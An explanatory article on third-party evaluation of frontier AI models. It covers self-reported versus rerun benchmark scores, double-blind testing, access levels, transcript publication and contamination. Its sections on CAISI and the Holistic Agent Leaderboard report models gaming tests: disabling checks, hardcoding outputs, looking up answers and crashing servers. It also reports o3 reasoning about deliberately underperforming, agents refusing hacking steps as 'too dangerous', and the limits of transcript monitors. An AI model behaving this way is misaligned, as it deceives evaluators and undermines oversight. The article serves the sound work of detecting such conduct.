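# Independent evaluation of new frontier AI models: published tasks and transcripts, and blind external panels

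## What outsiders check when a new model is released

In independent evaluation, people or organizations outside an AI developer, called third-party evaluators, test the developer's claims about its models. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer usually publishes a system card with each frontier model, reporting its own test results and safety findings. Third-party evaluators try to establish how far those results hold, sometimes before the release and sometimes months after it.

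Capability scores are the most visible part of a release. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the American company Anthropic. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares that claim with CAISI's own measurements. Developers also report safety findings, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. The most important claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives this example: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

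It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Success on a task proves the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have been prompted badly, or may have recognised the test and held back. Developers also have less incentive to test thoroughly when they need a low score. A company that has to show its model is useless to a bioweapons maker benefits from a half-hearted test, which will produce a low score, while a company selling a coding model benefits from a generous test because it wants a high one.

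Self-reported results are open to doubt because one company builds the model, chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. The results can mislead even if nobody is dishonest. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the writer of OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, traces how companies ran that benchmark (500 real software faults for a model to repair) from one release to the next. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and Claude 4 on all 500. It averaged scores over 5 attempts per task for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI reported results on 477 tasks. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that reruns public benchmarks, attributes the omissions to problems with computing infrastructure. Even so, a model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would drop to 76% if it failed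 all 23 of the missing ones.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts two episodes that look worse. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it came out only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and released a substantially different version to the public.

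Outside checks remain uncommon for many models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found third-party evaluations in eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Twenty-two of the reports took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so readers cannot always tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from how they were tested.

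### One test run from start to finish

An invented coding task shows how a model is scored. A small program for a lending library charges one day too much in late fees whenever a loan runs across 29 February. The model is given a two-sentence fault report and a copy of the program's files, and it has to find and repair the fault. It succeeds if the repaired program passes all twelve checks, which the model does not see.

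A language model only produces text, so the evaluator needs a harness, the software that operates the model during a test. The harness starts an isolated virtual computer, copies the files into it and sends the model its instructions. It gives the model tools, here a command line and a file editor, and sets limits, perhaps forty tool calls. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result. The model opens the fee calculation, tests it with a few dates, changes two lines and writes that it has finished.

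The transcript is the full record of this run: the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning where available. A grader then scores the run. Here the grader is a program that runs the twelve checks. No such program exists for a research plan or a legal memo, so the grader is a person or another language model, called an LLM judge.

A single run proves little because a model's output varies between attempts. Anthropic therefore runs several attempts, which it calls trials, on each task. If the model repairs the library program in four trials out of five, its score for that task is 0.8, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If the average is 80% on 100 tasks with one trial each, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%.

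The rule for counting successes can affect a score more than sampling error does. A model that solves every task half the time scores 50% if each attempt counts, and 87.5% if the evaluator gives credit for any success in three attempts (1 − 0.5³). Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The public usually sees the score as a labeled bar in a chart, with the counting rule in a footnote if it is given at all.

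Even a simple test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI compared four public code packages for running the same multiple-choice science test. The packages differed in their instructions to the model and in their default temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is.

### How a claimed 80% can mislead

Suppose now that the developer of the model in the example announces 80%. The number may be an accurate record of what the grader returned and still give a false picture, for any of these reasons:

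- Contamination. The library program and its repair were on the public web, and the model met both in training.
- A wrong answer key. One of the twelve checks expects the wrong fee, or rejects a correct repair because it differs from the one the task's author had in mind.
- Cheating. The model finds the file with the checks and writes code that returns the expected fees without calculating them.
- A favourable harness. The developer's set-up gives its own model better tools, more time or more helpful instructions than the rival models received.
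- A biased grader. An LLM judge prefers long answers, or answers in a style like its own, whatever their quality.
- Selective reporting. The developer ran ten benchmarks and printed the six on which the model did well.
- A different model. The tested version had settings or tuning that the released version lacks.

Most of these problems raise the score. A wrong answer key can lower it just as easily, and a poor harness will hide abilities that a better one would reveal. A score that is too low matters more in a test for dangerous abilities than in a coding test, because it gives false reassurance about the model's safety.

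These problems also have different remedies. A second party that repeats the run with the same tasks and harness may catch a misreported number or a switched model, but any contamination will affect the repeat run too. Reading the transcripts exposes cheating and some errors in the answer key. Only someone who chose the list of tests before seeing the results can detect selective reporting.

### Blind tests and access to the model

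The word "blind" has three meanings in this field, and people who recommend blind testing do not always have the same one in mind.

"Blind" can mean that the developer does not see the tasks, which the evaluator holds out, or keeps unpublished, so that the developer cannot train on them. In blind grading, the judges do not know which model or person produced the work. *UI-Bench* (2025) compares AI tools that build apps from a written description, using expert votes in 4,075 blinded matches between pairs of results. The evaluator can also be blind, testing a model without seeing its weights, which the developer guards as its main commercial asset.

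A double-blind test of an AI model hides the tasks from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluators. Google DeepMind (2026) described such a test of a Gemini model in August 2026. The model ran on the test questions inside a secure computing enclave, which let each side verify cryptographically that its own material stayed private. OpenMined, whose software managed the exchange, names the evaluators in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* as AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. A test can be double-blind in this sense even if the graders know whose answers they are grading.

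What an evaluator can find also depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but cannot look inside it.
- With grey-box access, they get a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
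- With white-box access, they get a full view of the internals, including the activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it works) and the gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output).

Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Evaluators can't try every possible question, so the result depends heavily on how skilfully they draw out the model's abilities. Safeguards on a public version can also hide those abilities, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers sometimes give evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of its models both with and without safety mitigations, and let several organisations read the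 models' reasoning directly. Some evaluators carry out embedded assessments, in which they work inside the developer's premises and systems under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators don't need to negotiate access to open-weight models. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

### What outside assessment is for, and who does it

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three purposes, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

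Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure what they are meant to, or follow the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. A rerun needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. A review of the test design will not reveal a programming error in how the developer ran the test. A review of the safety argument relies on documents that describe what the developer intended, which may differ from what it put in place.

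Robustness means testing the same claim by a different method that the assessor chooses, including trying to break the safeguards. The Forum uses "third party" more loosely than usual here, since it includes internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who help design a test.

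OpenAI's practice fits the scheme fairly well. When it prepared its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate the worst that a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so the company sought confirmation by asking outsiders to review its methods and results, and it changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations. For GPT-5, it invited outside organisations to apply their own tests of autonomy, deception and offensive cybersecurity, which counts as robustness. It also had biology experts try out their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice. This last exercise is closest to supplementation and least resembles a check, because the experts' judgement went into the company's own assessment.

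Four kinds of outside organization test new models. Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI test for risks to national security and public safety. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, examined a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nonprofits such as METR design their own tasks, which METR uses to measure how much work a model can do on its own. Benchmark makers such as the ARC Prize Foundation write and maintain a test, and may keep part of it private. Commercial firms test under contract or publish comparisons. The security company Irregular assessed GPT-5, and Artificial Analysis runs models from many developers through a standard set of tests.

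### Self-reported scores against reruns

Epoch AI checked how often developers' published scores hold up when someone else runs the test. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions requiring graduate-level knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested itself and compared the published score with its own.

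| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's rerun (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and the rerun scores was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral had published no score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed. Of the other seven scores, which developers reported themselves, six were slightly higher than the rerun scores, and the seven were 1.1 points higher on average.

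In any single case, the comparison could detect only a fairly serious exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors run from 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. GPQA Diamond is also among the easier tests to repeat, because it has fixed questions with four options each and uses no tools. Results on coding tests depend far more on the harness. The comparison also can't show whether a model saw the questions in training, since that would raise both scores.

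Larger gaps occur on the same test. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because score reports often omit the prompt and temperature.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a newer and wider comparison from an AI safety research fellowship programme, is less favourable to the developers. It covers 194 pairs of scores, each with a developer's score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

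The size of that gap is uncertain. Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, describes the comparison as the work of a single fellow, and only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides. He used a language model to match model and test names across databases, and his own audit found 27 methodological problems. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is inconsistent with 5.0. The direction of the gap is more credible than its size, since Epoch AI's figures tend the same way. Neither comparison shows why the developers' scores are higher, and a set-up better suited to the model would raise them without any misreporting.

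CAISI (2026) suggests that the choice of tests can matter more than the accuracy of any one score. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. But on a set of benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 91%, but 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

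That difference does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, because rewriting programs and answering science questions are different skills. Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI is part of a government that regards Chinese AI as a competitor, although it removed one obvious way of steering the result by committing to the tests beforehand.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI again reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond, as well as its score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. CAISI ran its other mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that did little more than specify the answer format. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release, but on PortBench it measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models Z.ai had named as closest to GLM-5.2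 in performance. Z.ai had reported no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse, so CAISI had no developer figures to check in those areas.

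## The case for publishing tasks and transcripts

PortBench is unpublished, so anyone who doubts CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on it has to decide how far to trust CAISI. Supporters of open records want evaluators to publish the tasks, grading rules and full transcripts, so that readers need less trust in the evaluator's skill and motives. Sceptics could then rescore the runs, look for errors the evaluator missed and use the data to study new questions.

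Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out this position in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They use "log analysis" to mean the systematic reading of transcripts, and "agents" are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. They point out that a benchmark score justifies using an agent only if the score reflects real ability, the ability carries over to real work, and the agent does nothing dangerous along the way. A pass or fail result alone can't establish any of this, since an agent can pass by copying a repair from the project's later history without diagnosing the fault, or fail because a tool crashed rather than because it lacked the ability.

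They therefore want developers to release the transcripts of their own evaluations by default, with restricted access where needed. They also propose a public register of known faults in each benchmark, because reports of these faults are now scattered across blog posts, papers and social media threads.

### New findings in old runs

The maintainers of SWE-bench publish the transcripts behind its leaderboard. After users discovered that agents could look up later fixes in a project's version history, the transcripts made it possible to assess how much this loophole had affected existing leaderboard scores, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation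 did not settle which was right.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a full rescoring of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. They used a score called pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores only 0.8⁵, or 33%. For runs by 13 models, they gave LLM judges the prompt, transcript and official answer, but not the original result, and asked whether each run deserved credit. They then checked each question by hand.

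Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents had averaged under 2% on them. The researchers developed their criteria from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were probably more likely to find errors that made agents fail than errors that let agents wrongly pass.

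After finishing, they learned that Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults. That agreement makes the findings more credible, but two teams did much of the same work, which a public register would have prevented.

The same transcripts also show how easily a customer can talk an agent into breaking the rules, which the benchmark does not score. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for an exception. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. Thirteen tasks are too few to rank models precisely, but an airline choosing between these two would want to know about a difference that large.

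### How CAISI searched its transcripts for cheating

CAISI has run too many evaluations for its staff to read every transcript, so it built a system in which language models do the first reading. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the project for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the system works:

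1. CAISI writes a rubric for each benchmark, with a category for every known way of cheating on it and an "other" category for anything new.
2. Each category comes with examples of what to include and what to exclude. On a coding test, for instance, reading a newer version of the code would count, while installing a package that the task requires would not.
3. The reviewing model receives the rubric, the whole transcript, the original score and the intended solution, such as the official repair for a software fault.
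4. For each category that applies, the reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It adds an "unintended solution" flag if the cheating led directly to a successful result.
5. CAISI combines the scores of several reviewing models and reports a detection if their average confidence is at least 5.

The flag in the fourth step matters because most cheating attempts fail, and failed attempts do not inflate the score. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

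The system needed a lot of adjustment. CAISI started with deliberately oversensitive reviewers, which flagged any internet search, and refined the rubric by reading what they flagged. The reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether a model had solved its task, so CAISI gave them the original score as well. They also wrongly flagged legitimate solutions, especially in hacking challenges, until CAISI supplied the intended solutions.

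| Benchmark | Task | How models cheated | Runs passed by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking challenge | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a real software fault | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a real software fault | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
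| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Attack a server through a specified vulnerability | Overwhelmed the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, and all five cases of code written merely to get past the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Those cases account for about one percentage point of its score. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by searching the web. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that the problem was mainly with the tasks.

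CAISI found that unsuccessful cheating was much more common than successful cheating. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. The runs involved models from 2025 and earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. Outsiders can't reproduce the highest rate because CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks.

CAISI responded by closing the loopholes. It now runs coding tests offline, restricts cyber tests to approved websites and tells models that crashing the server in some other way counts as failure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators still need transcripts even with better tests, because no designer can foresee every shortcut in a long task. CAISI's experience supports this, since it wrote these rules after reading what the models had done.

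An evaluator runs a test to predict what a model will do elsewhere, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that a success counts for less if a small change in the environment would undo it. Overwhelming a small test server with a flood of data, for example, is little evidence of whether the model can exploit the vulnerability it was given. Some would still count it as a success, because a real attacker who wants a server offline doesn't care which method works. If the purpose is to find out what damage a model could do, evaluators should also record the unexpected method, which they can find only in the transcript.

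### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's scores concealed

The largest open record of this kind comes from a university-led project. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team shared all the transcripts, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from model calls.

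The team searched the transcripts with Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce that uses language models to look for a described behaviour. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which sets research tasks on the web, agents found the official answer eight times, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two scientific coding benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their programs to get past the tests.

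Some agents did other things that would have been harmful outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that only records success gives the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details, although any company would consider the leak worse.

The transcripts also showed failures that had little to do with ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even though it had found the right information. But an obstacle in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded.

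The team found a serious fault in a ready-made harness it had taken from the official repository for a customer-service benchmark. The harness's sample dialogues included actual test tasks. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and it discarded the results. A leaderboard that published only scores could have displayed those results indefinitely.

Sharing transcripts also spreads the cost of research. The average run cost less than $2, but the team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because it expected to pay about $20,000. Someone who wants to study how agents handle credit cards, for example, can now start from the existing transcripts. The main analysis covered less than 8% of them, so other researchers still have much to study.

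The team checked a sample of the transcripts Docent had flagged to see whether the flags were right. This check measures false alarms but not how many cases Docent missed, so the eight recovered answers on AssistantBench are best read as a minimum.

### How many transcripts to read

An outsider without such tools can still learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose that a share q of the runs is tainted, meaning that cheating or a fault in the test produced the result. A transcript chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − q, and n independently chosen transcripts are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one tainted run is therefore

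1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 2% of runs are tainted, a reader who samples 150 has a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ chance, or about 95%, of finding at least one. When the tainted share q is small, a reader needs roughly 3/q transcripts to reach 95%. At CAISI's rate for CVE-Bench, 4.8%, that is 61 transcripts. At its Cybench rate of 0.3% it is about 1,000, and at 0.1% about 3,000. A weekend of reading could have exposed the problem with CVE-Bench, but not the ones with SWE-bench Verified. CAISI says it uses automated reviewers for the same reason, because spot checks may miss rare behaviour.

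The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every tainted run they read. If they recognise only half, q becomes q/2, and the chance of finding one in 150 transcripts falls from 95% to 78%. Tainted runs are hard to recognise when the agent's shortcut looks like competent work or when the reader does not know the intended solution. The formula also assumes a random sample, so it does not apply if the developer chooses which 150 transcripts to publish.

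Finding one tainted run doesn't establish how common tainted runs are. A reader who finds three in 150 runs would estimate 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 6%. A reader who finds none in 150 can conclude only that the share is probably below 2%.

A reader with a specific suspicion can find problems more efficiently by choosing which transcripts to read than by sampling at random. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may conceal a shortcut, and at runs that ended near a limit, which may point to a fault in the set-up. They also suggest runs in which a model solved a hard task but failed easier ones. A sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common the problems are without correcting for the selection.

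### Long transcripts and unreliable reviewers

Publishing transcripts achieves little if nobody reads them. A run in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averages about 115,000 tokens of model calls, although some of that is earlier text resent at each step. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. The institute looked for refusals, tool faults and typical model failures, and published the study to encourage other evaluators to check their own transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues accept that reading transcripts takes substantial resources, but think evaluators skip it because nobody holds them to account.

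Open records are useful even with few readers, though, because one person who notices a loophole can tell everyone else, as happened with SWE-bench. Language models can also do most of the reading. One objection is that this replaces an unreliable grader with an unreliable reviewer, whose work someone must then check.

The objection is reasonable, because LLM reviewers make well-known errors. Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, list several. Some reviewers start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. Others report content that isn't there or lose track of material in the middle of a long text. Reviewers can also have the same biases as other LLM judges.

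The guide recommends seven steps: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some by hand, sharpen the question, build the automated reviewer, validate it and analyse the results. In its worked example, agents scored unexpectedly low on hacking tasks. The researchers read a few transcripts by hand and found that some agents had declined steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to a refusal that lasts throughout the run, and had a language model apply it.

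Researchers can answer the objection by validating the reviewer. People label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the reviewer's verdicts, and the researchers measure how often the reviewer agrees with the human labels. The sample has to include transcripts that the reviewer did not flag, or the researchers won't learn what it missed. Kirgis and colleagues add that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model may review transcripts competently even if it performs poorly as an agent.

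Published transcripts are a further safeguard because a second team can run a different reviewer over the same runs and compare the results. This is easier if evaluators use compatible formats, which Kirgis and colleagues call for. The open-source tool Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, is a step in that direction. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI helped shape its features.

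None of this protects against a model that conceals what it is doing. UK AISI told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that it can currently detect cheating through manual review and monitoring by language models, but that future models may hide it better.

### When the developer withholds the reasoning

A transcript is most informative when it includes the model's reasoning, but developers often withhold the raw version. This matters most for detecting deliberate underperformance. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high physics score would bring a penalty and that it should therefore answer incorrectly. Without the reasoning, a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its output showed no sign that it had considered doing so.

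Much of what CAISI found would be visible without the reasoning, because it consists of actions that appear in the tool calls, such as downloading the repaired code or disabling a check. Transcripts without reasoning are therefore good evidence about most cheating on coding and hacking tests, but weak evidence about a model's intentions.

Some outsiders negotiate access to the raw reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in December 2026, in which Transluce's staff may read raw reasoning from a handful of models and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The public will get Transluce's conclusions and some of the evidence,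 which is less than supporters of open records want.

### Proofs that computers can check and proofs that need readers

Outsiders can sometimes verify a model's mathematical work without trusting anyone's judgement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

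Anyone can download a Lean proof and run the check. If a step does not follow, the check fails, regardless of who wrote the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, but the gap is easy to find. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no such gaps.

The October release was less complete. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others need expert readers, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of them might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two related ones, and adds that OpenAI revised 14 others. Infobae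 credits outside experts with finding the error, while Mint credits OpenAI.

Expert reading is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. He could not check the proof in practice, even though it had been published.

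Even when Lean accepts a proof, somebody has to confirm that the statement it verified, which is written in Lean's own language, matches the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The team could find the mismatch because both versions were public. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's 1,147-page proof of a result in Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, because OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists considers it.

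A correct proof is also poor evidence about the model that produced it. The manuscripts are the model's finished work, and OpenAI added only abridged summaries of the reasoning for ten of the 372 families. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, readers can't tell which kinds of problem the model fails on. Dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give a success rate either, because a family can contain several results. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of how often the model succeeds, even though anyone can check the proofs.

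Most agent transcripts resemble the manuscripts without a Lean version, because no program can establish that an agent solved its task in the intended way. Somebody has to read the transcript and judge. Anyone can rerun a coding task's tests, but CAISI's cases show that code can pass them without fixing the fault.

### Limiting contamination

The most serious objection to publishing tasks is contamination, since developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Publishing only the transcripts does not help much, because a transcript usually contains the task and often a solution. A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test, even if they appeared after its training ended. Models did look up answers during the test in CAISI's Cybench cases.

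Open records also make this problem worse in one respect. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when they could see the intended solutions, so an outsider repeating the review needs them too. But test-makers most want to keep those solutions out of training data.

One compromise is delayed release, in which the evaluator keeps the tasks private while they are in use and publishes them with the transcripts after replacing them. Outsiders can then check the old results, and contamination of the retired tasks does not affect current scores. But if the evaluator publishes a year after a model's release, customers and regulators will already have acted on the score. The evaluator must also keep writing new tasks, and a new set may be harder or easier than the old one, which makes models hard to compare over time.

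An evaluator can instead publish a representative part of the test and keep the rest private, as CAISI suggests. Readers can then judge the quality of the tasks and the grading from the published part. They have to trust that this part is representative, unless the evaluator chose it by a random procedure that others can verify. If a later model does much better on the published tasks than on the private ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

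To guard against accidental contamination, test-makers can place a canary string, which is a long, unique sequence of characters, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. An outsider can also ask a finished model to complete the string, and a model that does so was almost certainly trained on it. Failing to complete it proves little, because models don't memorise all their training data. The method also depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies or paraphrases a task without the string, for example in a blog post about solutions.

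With gated access, the evaluator gives the tasks and transcripts only to approved people, usually under an agreement not to redistribute them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend gated access and the removal of personal details for transcripts that raise concerns about contamination, trade secrets or privacy. CAISI similarly suggests that test-makers share solutions on request. Gated access also suits tasks that are too hazardous ever to publish.

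Gated access keeps most of a record's usefulness, since approved researchers can rescore runs and search them for cheating. But other people can't check the record for themselves, so they have to trust those researchers and the organisation that selected them. That organisation may be the developer, which has a reason to refuse its harshest critics. A published list of who applied and who was refused, like the one Transluce promises for its own requests to OpenAI, would at least let outsiders see whether that happens.

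## The case for keeping test tasks secret from the developer

Gated access still gives a test's solutions to people who could pass them on. Supporters of secret testing would rather not share the tasks at all while the test is in use. They argue that a test measures ability only if neither the model nor its makers have prepared for its particular items. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a contaminated model to a student whose perfect score is meaningless because they peeked at the exam paper.

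An evaluator uses a sample of a hundred software faults to estimate how a model would handle the many thousands it will meet in real work. The estimate is sound only if the model is no more familiar with the sample than with the rest. Training the model on the sample, deliberately or by accident, makes its score unrepresentative even if all its answers are correct.

Secrecy also changes how developers direct their effort. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues draw on economic models in which one party sets a test and another wants to do well on it. If the test-taker knows exactly what earns credit, it can work on only that. In a model by Ederer and colleagues, the test-setter announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results, so the test-taker has to spread its effort over both. Truong and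 colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions, and that openness can be better when developers respond to a known test by really improving.

One proposal is to keep a test's questions, answer keys and scoring rules secret, but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For example, the owner of the SAT, an American university entrance test, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

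### How test items reach a model

Test items can enter a model's training in several ways:

- Public pages. Developers train on text from much of the web, which includes copies of benchmarks and discussions of their solutions.
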